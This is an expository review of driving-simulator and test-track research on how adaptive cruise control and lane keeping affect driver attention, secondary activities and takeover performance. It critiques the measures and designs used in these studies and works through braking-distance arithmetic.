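Eye trackers show where drivers look. In the simulator used for *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), an infrared camera behind the steering wheel takes 60 images a second, and software calculates face direction, eye opening and gaze angle. Researchers divide the driver's view into areas. A common measure is percent road center, the share of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on something) that fall within a small circle around the point where the driver looks most often.

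Percent road center doesn't show how long each glance away from the road lasts. In one minute, a driver might look away 12 times for 1 second each or twice for 6 seconds each. Both patterns leave 80 percent of the time for the road, but at 112 km/h the car travels about 190 m during a 6-second glance. Mirror glances also lower the percentage, although they are part of good driving. Studies should therefore report the longest glances and where they went, as well as the percentage.

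Eye direction is also a poor measure of alertness, because a tired, less vigilant driver may still be facing the road. In *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), 28 people spent one hour driving a simulator by hand and another supervising partial automation. With automation, their eyes were closed more of the time, and recordings of their brain activity showed stronger alpha, beta and theta waves, which the researchers interpret as signs of fatigue and declining vigilance. These signs increased during both drives and appeared in the brain recordings earlier than in the behavioral measures.

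Detection tasks measure how quickly drivers notice a signal. In the first experiment of *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), a diamond appeared on each side of the middle screen. One turned into a triangle every 242 m on average, and drivers had 5 seconds to press the matching button.

The average reaction time can mislead if it leaves out missed signals. Suppose one driver answers all 25 signals in 1.2 seconds each, while another answers 15 in 1 second each and misses 10. The second driver has the faster average, but counting each miss as 5 seconds raises it to (15 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 25 = 2.6 seconds. Signals on the road screen also give drivers a reason to keep looking at it, so a detection task can suppress the inattention the experimenter wants to measure.

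On the NASA Task Load Index, the most common workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers report only the overall score, but if effort falls by 20 points and frustration rises by 20, an average of the six ratings does not change. In the 2016 experiments, automation reduced physical demand and effort, but people found automated speed control more frustrating than driving by hand. People usually fill in the questionnaire after the drive, so their ratings cannot show which moments were hard.

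### Does ACC free attention?

Researchers at the University of Southampton got conflicting results from the same simulator and the same assigned task. Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1997) found that drivers gave more correct answers with adaptive cruise control (ACC) than without it, but Young and Stanton (2002) found no difference. Young and Stanton (2004) tried to explain the discrepancy.

The 1997 drives lasted two minutes, compared with ten in 2002, and the car ahead was slower. But the 1997 result was probably due to practice, as explained earlier.

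Young and Stanton considered two reasons why ACC had not helped in 2002. Steering on a winding road might have been so demanding that it masked any relief from ACC. Or ACC might have had too little to do, because the car ahead never changed speed. They tested each idea on 12 experienced drivers, who drove manually, with ACC, with automatic steering and with both systems, in a balanced order.

| Study | Driving task | More correct answers with ACC? |
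|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues, 1997 | Follow a car at a steady 80 km/h | Yes, but ACC always came after manual driving |
| Young and Stanton, 2002 | Curves and straights, car ahead at a steady 112 km/h | No |
| Young and Stanton, 2004, experiment 1 | Straight road, car ahead at a steady 112 km/h | No |
| Young and Stanton, 2004, experiment 2 | Curves and straights, car ahead repeatedly braking from 112 to 48 km/h | Yes |

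On the straight road, ACC still did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, so masking by steering does not explain the 2002 result. Automatic steering did increase it, even without curves. In the second experiment, the car ahead braked at irregular intervals of 14 to 54 seconds. Drivers answered more questions with ACC than when driving manually, still more with automatic steering, and the most with both.

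This supports the earlier point that ACC frees little attention behind a steady car, but the evidence comes from comparing separate groups of 12. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the effects differ. The benefit of ACC in the second experiment was about 0.8 standard deviations of the drivers' individual changes, and the first experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In a stronger test, the same people would follow both a steady and an unsteady car to see whether ACC helps more with the unsteady one.

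The workload ratings and task scores also differed on the straight road, where drivers felt that ACC reduced their workload but did not answer more questions. Young and Stanton suggest that people notice when a system takes over part of their job, whether or not that part was using up attention. Across all four conditions, lower workload ratings went with more correct answers (a correlation of −0.60). But that figure comes from 48 pairs of scores, four from each driver, so it partly reflects how both measures changed as the car did more of the driving.

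In the second experiment, ACC freed some of the drivers' attention, but they still left their lane about as often as when driving manually. Young and Stanton wonder whether steering was already as good as people can make it, or whether drivers were keeping their workload steady. The assigned task may also explain the result, because it gave drivers another use for any spare attention.

### Films and snacks at Leeds

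In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012), researchers at the University of Leeds had 49 people drive a simulated motorway three times, for about 45 minutes each time. The drivers could take along magazines, puzzles, snacks, makeup or a DVD and use them whenever they liked. Everyone first drove manually. On the second drive, 25 people had ACC and 24 had a lane keeping system that steered continuously. On the third, everyone had both systems.

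| Share of the drive with a DVD playing | ACC group | Lane keeping group |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| ACC or lane keeping | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Both systems | 23.1% | 43.7% |

Lane keeping increased DVD watching, but ACC alone made almost no difference. Carsten and colleagues think this is because drivers have to look at the road ahead to steer, whereas controlling speed on an open motorway mostly means reacting to changes. De Winter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who steer need to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every 3 seconds, which leaves little time to watch a DVD.

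The comparison between the groups is weaker than the table suggests, since they did not differ significantly with one system (p = 0.09) or with both (p = 0.08). The road may also have exaggerated the difference, because drivers with lane keeping met a car ahead only if they chose to exceed the speed limit. In dense traffic, they would have had to watch their distance from the car ahead, which might have left them less time for the DVD.

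Because manual driving always came first, people may also have watched the DVD more on later drives because they were bored with the road. The ACC group watched hardly any more on their second drive along the same road than on their first, which suggests that boredom had little effect at that point. It could still have contributed to the increase on the third drive.

The fixed order is a bigger problem for the heart rate results. Average heart rate fell from 83 to 78 beats per minute with ACC and from 81 to 74 with lane keeping. Carsten and colleagues interpret this as a drop in effort, but heart rate may also fall as people get used to a simulator. The study could not rule this out because it had no group that drove manually all three times.

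Drivers looked at the road center less as the car took over more of the driving, even among the 24 people who never played a DVD. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the tests, however, only 12 of these 24 in the ACC group and 5 in the lane keeping group had complete gaze data. Another weakness is that the researchers defined the road center as wherever the driver had looked most often within a moving 60-second window. If they applied this rule without correction, someone who watched a film for most of a minute would have moved the "center" onto the film, and the results would understate how much people looked away.

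In a related article from the same simulator, *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) compared manual driving with the two systems combined. They report that they balanced the order of these conditions. Their 49 drivers drove in both light traffic (500 vehicles an hour in each lane) and heavy traffic (1,500).

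Drivers had a DVD on for 2.6 percent of the time when driving manually and 32.5 percent with automation. Radio use rose from 41.1 to 54.1 percent with automation, and percent road center fell from 74.5 to 54.0. Drivers with automation looked at the road more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, while manual drivers looked at it equally often in both.

The two Leeds articles may not be independent. Combining the groups in Carsten's study gives a DVD share of 2.6 percent for manual driving and 33.2 percent with both systems, nearly the same as in Jamson's. Both studies had 49 drivers and drives of about 45 minutes. The articles describe the order of the drives differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking whether the studies shared drivers before pooling their results.

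How much people watched films in the simulator is probably a poor guide to ordinary trips, because a researcher had offered them the films and nothing on the road could hurt them. Carsten and colleagues also told drivers that the systems were 100 percent reliable, though they asked drivers to take the same care as in real life. The increase over manual driving is more informative, because people had the same films and the same safety in both conditions. It shows that many drivers will stop watching the road when a system makes this easy, but not how many would do so in their own cars.

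### Pooled results and a null result

The 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues combined results from simulators and real roads. Across 32 studies, average workload on a scale from 0 to 100 was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with ACC and 22.7 with speed and steering both automated. Across 12 studies, drivers completed 12 percent more tasks on an in-vehicle display with ACC than when driving manually, and 161 percent more when speed and steering were both automated.

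The task counts come from assigned tasks, so they measure spare capacity. Like the Southampton and Leeds results, they show that automating speed alone frees little attention, whereas automating steering as well frees a lot. For activities that drivers chose themselves, de Winter and colleagues reviewed the studies narratively because they differed too much to average. They concluded that drivers with both speed and steering automated are likely to take up activities unrelated to driving, and that drivers with only ACC do so to a lesser extent.

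The figures for full speed and steering control combine systems that the driver must supervise with systems that let the driver look away. A high task count is a warning sign for supervised systems but normal use for the others. This mixture may also help explain why a later meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, which Halin and colleagues describe, found no significant drop in workload between manual driving and partial automation, since supervising can itself be work. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for people who are used to automation or who drive with it for a long time. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) likewise argue that experience with automation can make traffic seem less complex, so they compared Tesla owners with newcomers.

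Vollrath, Briest and Oeltze (2010) found that drivers completed no more of a secondary task with cruise control or ACC than when driving by hand. Their report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, *Auswirkungen des Fahrens mit Tempomat und ACC auf das Fahrerverhalten*, led to a journal article in 2011. Eleven users of ordinary cruise control and 11 non-users each drove a moving-base simulator three times, once by hand, once with cruise control and once with ACC. The task was a visual search on two stretches of highway, and it worsened their lane keeping to a similar degree in all three drives.

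Vollrath and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers were not misusing the systems. But the researchers supplied the task and chose where it would appear, so the result does not show whether drivers would have started a task of their own. With a sample of 22, the study could also have missed a modest increase.

In the same study, drivers slowed down during the secondary task when they drove without assistance, but less so with cruise control or ACC. Both systems also delayed drivers' response to new speed limits and fog by about 5 seconds. Slowing down is a common way to make up for divided attention, but when a system holds the speed, the driver has to decide to lower the setting or switch the system off. Two drivers can therefore complete the same number of tasks while one of them has less time to react, so experimenters should record speed during the secondary task as well as over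 the whole drive.

### Slower hazard detection on a test track

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) ran their experiment on a test track, not in a simulator. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another car under three conditions in counterbalanced order. Without ACC, they kept an average headway of 2 seconds. With ACC, the headway was 1.4 seconds in one condition and 2.4 seconds in the other. They also had two tasks, finding items and responding to a hazard signal.

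With ACC, drivers in Rudin-Brown and Parker's experiment found significantly more items per minute but took longer to respond to the hazard signal. They seem to have given the search more attention than ACC freed, since otherwise they could have found more items and still noticed hazards as quickly as before. Here an assigned task does provide evidence of weaker supervision, because Rudin-Brown and Parker also measured how quickly drivers responded to the hazard signal. But they had asked drivers to search, so the experiment does not show that drivers would look away without being asked.

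The effect was strongest in drivers who scored high on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences. This suggests that the effect depended partly on drivers' priorities and not just on the limits of attention. Lane position also varied more with ACC, again mostly among sensation seekers. All the drivers said they relied on ACC to keep a safe distance, and they trusted it more after using it.

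How much a slower response matters depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead. A driver who reacts 0.3 seconds later at a headway of 2.4 seconds still has more time than one who reacts normally at 2 seconds, but at 1.4 seconds the delay adds to the danger of the shorter gap. Researchers should therefore report detection times separately for each ACC setting.

### When drivers under mental load use ACC

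Distraction could also affect whether people use automation. If people with ACC on are more likely to be on the phone, ACC may have encouraged them to call, or they may have switched it on because they wanted to call. Halin and colleagues tested whether mental load leads people to use ACC. In half the drives in their 2025 experiment, a recorded voice asked drivers to add pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 83 and 42.

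Averaged over three levels of traffic, the 29 drivers had ACC on for 48.3 percent of the time with the arithmetic task and 48.4 percent without it. ACC use varied more with traffic, falling from 52.5 percent on the quietest route to 42.5 percent on the busiest, which also had roadworks.

Some drivers said they had switched on ACC to help them cope with the arithmetic, but others said that being distracted in complex traffic made ACC harder to activate. These tendencies may have canceled each other out. The drivers may also have given sensible reasons for something they would have done anyway, so researchers should not rely on interviews to find out why drivers use a system.

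The null result applies to a task that drivers could do with their eyes on the road. They also could not plan for it, because the voice spoke at set points along the route. A driver about to type a message, however, can switch on ACC first. An experimenter could test whether drivers do this by letting them choose when to start a visual task and recording whether ACC use rises in the seconds before.

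Halin and colleagues also found that drivers kept a steadier lane position with ACC on, the opposite of Rudin-Brown and Parker's result. But many of their drivers avoided ACC in town and near traffic lights, so the steadier lane position may be due to the roads where they used it. Rudin-Brown and Parker's comparison does not have this problem because it was made on a test track.

### Is looking away a reasonable use of freed attention?

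Drivers can reasonably ask what automation is for if they still have to watch the road as closely as before, and Carsten and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel fully justified in doing other things. In their experiment, a driver who believed the instructions had little to lose by watching a film. When researchers tell participants that a system never fails, glance counts partly measure whether participants believed them.

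There is also evidence that drivers can use freed attention well. *The Effect of Driving Automation on Drivers' Anticipatory Glances* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) compared two simulator experiments with 32 people each, one with manual driving and one with ACC and lane keeping combined. The experiments measured how long people looked at cues to what other traffic was about to do. In one scene, a car behind pulled out to overtake while a truck approached from the other direction, so an attentive driver could see that the overtaking car would soon have to cut in.

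Without a secondary task, people with automation spent 10 percentage points more of their time looking at such cues than manual drivers (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 16). Half of the people in each experiment could also do a search task on a screen at their own pace. Among them, this difference disappeared, and those with automation looked at the road 11 percentage points less than manual drivers. So automation can free attention for the road, but drivers may use it for something else if they can.

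He and colleagues compared drivers from two separate studies, so they did not randomly assign people to automation or manual driving. The experienced drivers in the automation study were also about six years older on average. Even so, the pattern agrees with de Winter and colleagues' conclusion that automation can improve situation awareness when people are motivated or instructed to look for things around them, and worsen it when they do something unrelated to driving.

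Jamson and colleagues see their heavy-traffic result as a sign that drivers take supervision more seriously when it matters. The result does show that drivers had not forgotten about the road, but traffic is easy to see, and many failures give no such warning. A driver who looks up when traffic builds may still miss a stopped vehicle that the radar filters out on an otherwise empty road.

They also suggest that entertainment helped offset the fatigue that comes with automation, but their data cannot show this because everyone had access to entertainment. Despite the films, drivers had their eyes closed for 3.8 percent of the time with automation and 1.8 percent without it. Comparing them with a group that had automation but nothing to watch or read would show whether the entertainment kept people more alert, and whether that was worth the time they spent looking away.

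Whether looking away is reasonable also depends on the level of automation, since conditional automation, unlike partial automation, is meant to let drivers stop watching the road. With partial automation, a glance at a screen is safe only if it ends before something goes wrong. An experimenter could test whether drivers are making an informed choice by offering them a film, telling half that the system is fully reliable and telling the rest which objects it cannot detect. If they are, those who know the limits should watch less of the film, keep their glances shorter and stop the film before stretches where such objects are likely.

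## Measuring how drivers take back control

Looking away from the road does no harm until the driver has to act. In a silent failure, the car gives no warning, so the driver has to notice that the ACC isn't slowing the car or that the car is drifting. With a takeover request, the car sounds a tone or shows a message, usually a few seconds before it reaches something it cannot handle.

Results from silent failures do not carry over to takeover requests, or vice versa, because a silent failure tests whether drivers were supervising the system, while a takeover request tests how quickly they can return to driving after an alarm. Someone watching a film may respond well to an alarm but drive into a stopped truck without one. Silent failures matter most for ACC and partial automation, while takeover requests matter most for conditional automation.

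In their 2014 review, de Winter and colleagues concluded that almost all drivers crash if automation fails unexpectedly and leaves them very little time, and that almost all avoid a collision if they get a timely warning. But the experiments behind this conclusion differed in how much time drivers had as well as in the warning. In one, by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), the automation failed and an alarm sounded 2 seconds before a curve, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. To measure an alarm's effect, an experimenter would have to stage the same failure with and without one, giving drivers the same time in both cases.

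### Takeover time, maneuver quality and crashes

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time to eyes on road | From the request to the first look at the road | Whether the driver understands the scene |
| Time to hands on wheel | From the request to touching the wheel | Whether the driver steers |
| Takeover time | From the request, or the start of a silent failure, to the first deliberate steering or pedal input | Whether it was the right input |
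| Maneuver duration | From the first input until the car has stopped or passed the hazard | Any delay before the first input |
| Minimum TTC | The lowest time to collision during the event | How the driver got out of danger |
| Peak braking and steering | The highest values during the maneuver | Whether the situation required them |
| Crashes | Collisions with the hazard or other traffic | Near misses |

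Several of these definitions follow *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), and the one for duration comes from *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026). The early measures are the easiest to record but are poor indicators of safety. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

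Studies also differ in when they start and stop timing a takeover. Azimi and colleagues count a takeover as starting when a pedal moves by more than 1 percent or the steering wheel turns by more than 1 degree. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) stopped timing when the driver pressed a button on the wheel. Damböck and colleagues (2013), whose work de Winter's team reviewed, started timing only when the driver first glanced at the hazard. When a car ahead braked hard, drivers took 1.60 seconds from that glance to brake with automation and 0.85 seconds when driving manually. Neither figure includes the time they spent looking elsewhere, which may be the largest part of the delay.

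A measure of the driver's first input has to count steering as well as braking. Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, describe an earlier experiment in which ACC completely failed to slow the car. In that experiment, 85 percent of drivers steered but only 50 percent braked, so recording only braking would have missed many responses.

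Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, and leaving them out makes the group look faster. In one of two experiments, Gomaa and colleagues coded these drivers as −2. Anyone who reuses such data needs to separate these codes from the measured times. If eight drivers respond after 2 seconds and two never respond, including the codes gives an average of (8 × 2 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2 seconds, which is shorter than any driver's actual time. It is better to report the share of drivers who responded within each second.

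Crash counts avoid these problems but don't record near misses. In another experiment that Nilsson and colleagues describe, the ACC failed to recognize a vehicle ahead. Every driver avoided a crash, but on average they responded only when the headway had fallen to 0.6 seconds.

### What a second of delay costs

Suppose that a car is doing 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when a takeover request sounds 5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. The obstacle is 139 m away. If the driver brakes after 2.5 seconds, 69 m remain, and the braking formula used earlier for collision warnings gives the deceleration needed to stop in time:

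27.8² / (2 × 69.4) ≈ 5.6 m/s²

This is hard braking, but an ordinary car can do it. After 3.5 seconds, 42 m remain, and the driver must brake at about 9.3 m/s², which is near or beyond what tires can provide on a dry road.

For a stationary obstacle, the formula simplifies to v / (2(T − t)), where v is the speed, T is the time budget (the time from the request to the collision if nobody acts) and t is the driver's delay.

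| Delay before braking | Deceleration needed with a 5-second budget | Deceleration needed with a 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 5.6 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 9.3 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | 13.9 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |

Each additional second of delay raises the deceleration needed to stop before the obstacle by more than the previous second did. With a 5-second budget, waiting 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5 raises it by 1.6 m/s², and waiting another second raises it by a further 3.7 m/s². If the tires allow at most 8 m/s², a driver who brakes after 3.5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

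An average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to safety. If takeover times were normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, 16 percent of drivers would take longer than 3.5 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the driver presses hard enough. But a driver who can change lanes may not need to stop.

### ACC failures without a warning

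In the experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1997), the ACC accelerated toward the car ahead without warning, and 4 of the 12 drivers hit it. With so few drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from 10 to 65 percent. The result shows that some people fail to regain control in time, but not that ACC made them less careful. The experiment had no comparison with manual driving, and a fair one seems hard to devise, since a car without ACC does not speed up by itself.

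Drivers can come upon a stationary queue with or without ACC, which allows such a comparison. Lena Nilsson included a queue among the critical situations in her 1995 experiment, reported in a paper reprinted as Nilsson (1996), *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations*. De Winter reports that 4 of the 10 drivers with ACC hit the queue, compared with 1 of the 10 without it. Josef Nilsson and colleagues (2013) report 5 with ACC. The difference between the groups is not significant with either count (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30 with four crashes and 0.14 with five).

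According to the 2013 article, the drivers had been told about the system's limits but failed to recognize that the queue required them to take over. A lack of information about the limits therefore cannot explain the crashes. A driver can know that ACC does not respond to stationary vehicles and still not realize in time that this applies to the queue ahead. Lena Nilsson suggests that drivers expected too much of the ACC or had overlearned their reactions, and found no sign that higher workload or lower alertness was responsible.

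Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues obtained a compatible result in their 2015 study of 26 people, some of whom already used ACC. Among the ACC users, safety margins in the critical situation were strongly related to how they thought ACC would behave there. Trust in the system made no difference. This suggests that training should teach drivers to recognize specific situations instead of just warning them not to trust the system.

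ACC did not slow braking in every situation. In the two other critical situations in the 1995 experiment, de Winter and colleagues report average braking reaction times of 1.11 and 1.33 seconds with ACC, compared with 1.17 and 1.49 seconds without it. According to Kovordányi's account, cited earlier, drivers with ACC braked later in two of the three situations, so the two summaries may be based on different measures. In the situation where the cars ahead braked hard, an alarm sounded when the ACC reached its braking limit, so drivers were warned of that failure.

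### Partial and complete braking failures

The 2013 study by Nilsson and colleagues tested whether the severity of an ACC failure matters. Forty-eight drivers, none of them regular ACC users, followed a car in a moving-base simulator at up to 110 km/h with a headway of 2 seconds. Each driver experienced two of four failures. In two of the four, the car ahead braked to a stop, and the ACC either did not brake or braked too weakly. A driver who did nothing would crash after just over 5 seconds if the ACC did not brake, and after 8 or 9 seconds if it braked too weakly.

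Drivers had more time when the ACC still braked a little, but 43 percent of them crashed, compared with 14 percent when it did not brake at all. Some may have felt the car slow down and assumed the ACC was dealing with the situation. The difference could also be due to chance, since the percentages would fit 9 and 3 crashes among 21 drivers each, which is not quite a significant difference (p = 0.09 if they were separate groups).

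The crash rates also don't measure how severe the collisions would be. The speeds and times in the article imply that a driver who did nothing would hit the car ahead at a closing speed of about 80 km/h after a complete failure, but at roughly 35 to 50 km/h after a partial one. Nilsson and colleagues recognize that keeping a faulty ACC running may confuse the driver about what it is doing, but can also reduce the speed of a crash.

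Drivers tended to change lanes instead of braking, but their accelerator pedal did not work. The researchers also excluded people who never settled behind the car ahead because they kept trying to overtake it. The remaining drivers may have been more patient than average, so their crash rates may not apply to people who dislike following other cars.

### Does automatic steering make failures harder to handle?

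Steering keeps drivers' eyes on the road, so people with adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone should notice a braking failure sooner than people whose car also steers itself. Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) tested this with 36 drivers in a moving-base simulator in *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*. Half had ACC alone and half also had automatic steering. The braking failures were complete, severe or moderate, and came without warning.

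De Winter reports that 43 percent of the drivers with both systems had collisions, compared with 22 percent of those with ACC alone. The researchers counted a collision when a driver passed the point of no return, not when an actual impact occurred.

The 43 percent cannot be a share of 18 drivers, because 7 drivers would be 39 percent and 8 would be 44 percent. Both percentages would fit if each driver faced three failures, with 23 collisions in 54 failures for one group and 12 in 54 for the other. If all 54 failures in each group were independent, the difference would be significant (p = 0.02). But one inattentive driver could account for three collisions, and drivers would no longer be surprised by the third failure. The result supports the idea that automatic steering makes failures more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages.

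Strand and colleagues also found that drivers handled complete failures worse than partial ones. This is the reverse of the 2013 result, although the two studies shared some researchers. Both results are plausible, because a complete failure is easier to notice but leaves less time to respond. An experimenter who tests only one severity could therefore reach either conclusion.

An experiment by Young (2000), summarized by de Winter and colleagues, found no difference between ACC alone and ACC with automatic steering in how many drivers responded when the ACC failed. The failure came just as the car ahead started braking, and 27 of 44 drivers responded with ACC alone, compared with 25 of 44 with both systems. The order of the failures mattered far more, with only 16 of the 44 drivers responding to the first failure and 36 to the second.

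### Takeover requests and time budgets

Gold and colleagues (2013) gave inattentive drivers in a simulator a takeover request either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach a stationary object. According to de Winter's summary of the experiment, drivers avoided the object in both conditions, but with 5 seconds they were less likely to look in the mirrors and over their shoulders, and more likely to brake instead of steering around the object without braking.

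A driver who changes lanes without checking is safe only if the next lane is empty, and a driver who brakes hard may be hit from behind. The crash count alone would have hidden these risks and made 5 seconds seem like enough. An experimenter can test for unchecked lane changes by sometimes placing a car in the blind spot.

Automation makes less difference when a request gives drivers enough time to take over. Radlmayr and colleagues used a tone to ask 48 drivers to take over while they were busy with a visual or mental task. According to de Winter and colleagues, takeovers averaged 2.37 seconds with automation, compared with 1.85 seconds for responses in manual driving, and the numbers of collisions were similar (7 and 5). Lee and colleagues (2007) found that drivers took 1.59 seconds to respond to a slowing car when the ACC's brakes failed, compared with 0.81 seconds when driving by hand.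 Drivers took longer to respond to the request than to the failure, but automation raised their response time by only about a quarter in the request experiment and nearly doubled it in the failure experiment. The scenes were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Drivers can take over badly even after a long warning. Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, in *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions*, mention a simulator study in which drivers had 60 seconds' notice before leaving an automated lane. The researchers still found the rate of collisions and incomplete lane changes unacceptable.

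In Varotto's own experiment, the message "Sensor failure!" appeared on the screen, ACC switched off, and speed dropped. Some of that drop occurred because the ACC slowed the car as it disengaged. A takeover study should separate the car's behavior during the handover from the driver's subsequent response.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover timing. Gomaa and colleagues summarize it as finding that the appropriate timing varies widely with the driver's characteristics, the secondary task and the surroundings. No single average can therefore serve as a standard time budget. A pooled average would also depend on how urgent the studied situations were, because drivers who have more time may take longer to take back control.

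*Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) shows how long drivers can take when nothing is urgent. Forty drivers approached a traffic jam in an automated car that could slow down by itself, while the next lane was still moving. They were deciding whether to change lanes, and most did. The fastest subgroup responded after 4.66 seconds on average and the slowest after 10.83. By the braking calculation, either delay would be far too long with a 5-second budget.

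The subgroup that responded fastest on average used a system that suggested changing lanes, and the slowest used one that only slowed the car. Each subgroup had only five drivers, so these averages are imprecise. Drivers who had recently practiced with automation generally responded sooner, but the researchers grouped drivers by their previous practice instead of assigning it.

### Hazards, traffic and secondary tasks

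Azimi and colleagues had 38 people respond to spoken takeover requests in a simulator. The hazard was either a crashed or stopped car in the left lane, or a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped. Before the request, drivers had no task, held a conversation, or did the 2-back memory task, in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. Each person completed all six combinations of hazard and task.

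Drivers without a secondary task took about 15 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian scene, 6.5 seconds longer than they took to clear the crash scene (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9 seconds). They also braked harder for the pedestrian. Waiting for a person in the road can take longer than passing a car in another lane, so the longer maneuver is not evidence of a worse takeover.

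Neither task had a significant effect on duration. In the pedestrian scene, the estimated effect of the memory task was almost zero, with a confidence interval of −2.4 to +2.5 seconds. But duration was measured from the driver's first input, so it cannot show whether the task delayed that input. According to the article, the car's movements were also recorded only once per second, which would be too coarse to reliably measure a half-second delay in a single takeover.

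Secondary tasks affected one measure of braking. In the crash scene, braking slowed drivers without a task by about 18 m/s and drivers with either task by 12 or 13 m/s. The drivers with a task may have changed lanes more smoothly or been less cautious. Azimi and colleagues tested many outcomes, so this isolated effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Drivers also rated the scenario as less mentally demanding and less frustrating with the memory task than with no task. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The task may have kept people alert during an otherwise dull ride, which would fit the suggestion from Leeds that entertainment offsets fatigue. Experimenters should check whether an assigned task increases workload rather than assume it does.

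Liang and colleagues tested 57 drivers on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometer and three levels of a similar memory task. Each driver completed nine takeovers, each with a 7-second time budget. The researchers used machine learning to predict takeover performance from drivers' characteristics, awareness of the situation and spare capacity, which is how capable they felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. The measures of awareness and spare capacity also included eye-tracking data.

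Predictions of when drivers would look back at the road had about 10 percent less error when they used awareness as well as driver characteristics. For predictions of the first deliberate input, adding spare capacity reduced the error by 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for awareness. Liang and colleagues conclude that awareness governs quick reflexes such as looking up, and that spare capacity matters more for conscious control.

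These results do not establish cause and effect. Drivers rated their capability after each takeover, so a slow response may have led them to give a low rating. Drivers who had often looked at the road could also be expected to look back at it quickly. Even the best model's predictions of when drivers would make their first input were typically off by about 1.1 seconds. With a 5-second time budget, a difference of that size could determine whether a driver stops hard or crashes.

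The researchers excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers from the analysis because the driver took over before the request or forgot to press the button that enabled manual control. A driver who forgets the button has failed to take over, so excluding those cases overstates how well drivers performed.

Gomaa and colleagues tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 people, who typed or searched a screen until they were asked to take over. They recommend longer budgets in heavy traffic, but shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. A short budget may make drivers respond faster, but cutting it from 8 to 4 seconds leaves more time for braking only if they respond more than 4 seconds sooner. Drivers who already responded within 4 seconds can't do that, so extra braking time can't justify the recommendation.

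### When a slow takeover is not adaptation

A slow takeover shows that a driver was not ready, but most takeover experiments cannot show that behavioral adaptation was the cause, mainly because the researchers assign the distraction. If drivers are told to type, for example, the delay measures how much typing slows the takeover. This is useful for choosing a time budget but does not show what drivers would choose to do.

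Some delay also arises because drivers using automation may have to move their hands and a foot into place, where a manual driver already has them. Waiting can also be sensible, since ACC can slow down for a car that cuts in. In a study by Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), ACC drivers braked 3.21 seconds after another car cut in, compared with 1.34 seconds for manual drivers, but they had less reason to act. Larsson, in *Automation and the nature of driving*, argues that such measures can make automation look riskier than it is unless researchers first establish how drivers use it. In a related experiment by the same three researchers, drivers took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and otherwise left it on.

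Drivers in these studies are often new users who have had little time to adapt. Liang and colleagues, for example, issued each takeover request 30 to 60 seconds after the automated drive began, which is hardly long enough for trust in the system to change how people watch the road.

Finally, many experiments stage several failures or requests in a single session, and the sessions in de Winter's review averaged only one hour. Young found that responses can change after a single failure, and researchers need repeated sessions, such as four drives on separate days, to see whether responses keep changing. They also need records of system disengagements on real roads to know how often drivers face such events.

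A better test of adaptation would end an uneventful drive with one silent failure, such as a stopped car that the ACC does not detect. One group would drive manually. A second would use ACC with automatic steering, with instructions to watch the road and no other task. A third would use the same systems but be free to read or watch a film. If both automation groups responded more slowly than the manual group, the delay would come at least partly from the automation itself. If only the third group was slower, and eye tracking showed them looking away, their own choices would probably be the cause. The test would need about 186 people, each tested only once, based on the earlier estimate that detecting an increase in crashes from 10 to 30 percent takes 62 drivers per group.

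## Following drivers over repeated sessions and after the system is removed

A driver who hits a stopped car on a first drive with adaptive cruise control (ACC) may have become careless, or may not yet know what the system can do. One session cannot show which, but several might. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), mistakes caused by poor understanding should become rarer with use, because drivers learn a system's limits as they run into them. The effects of behavioral adaptation should instead persist or grow, since it is largely automatic and continues over time.

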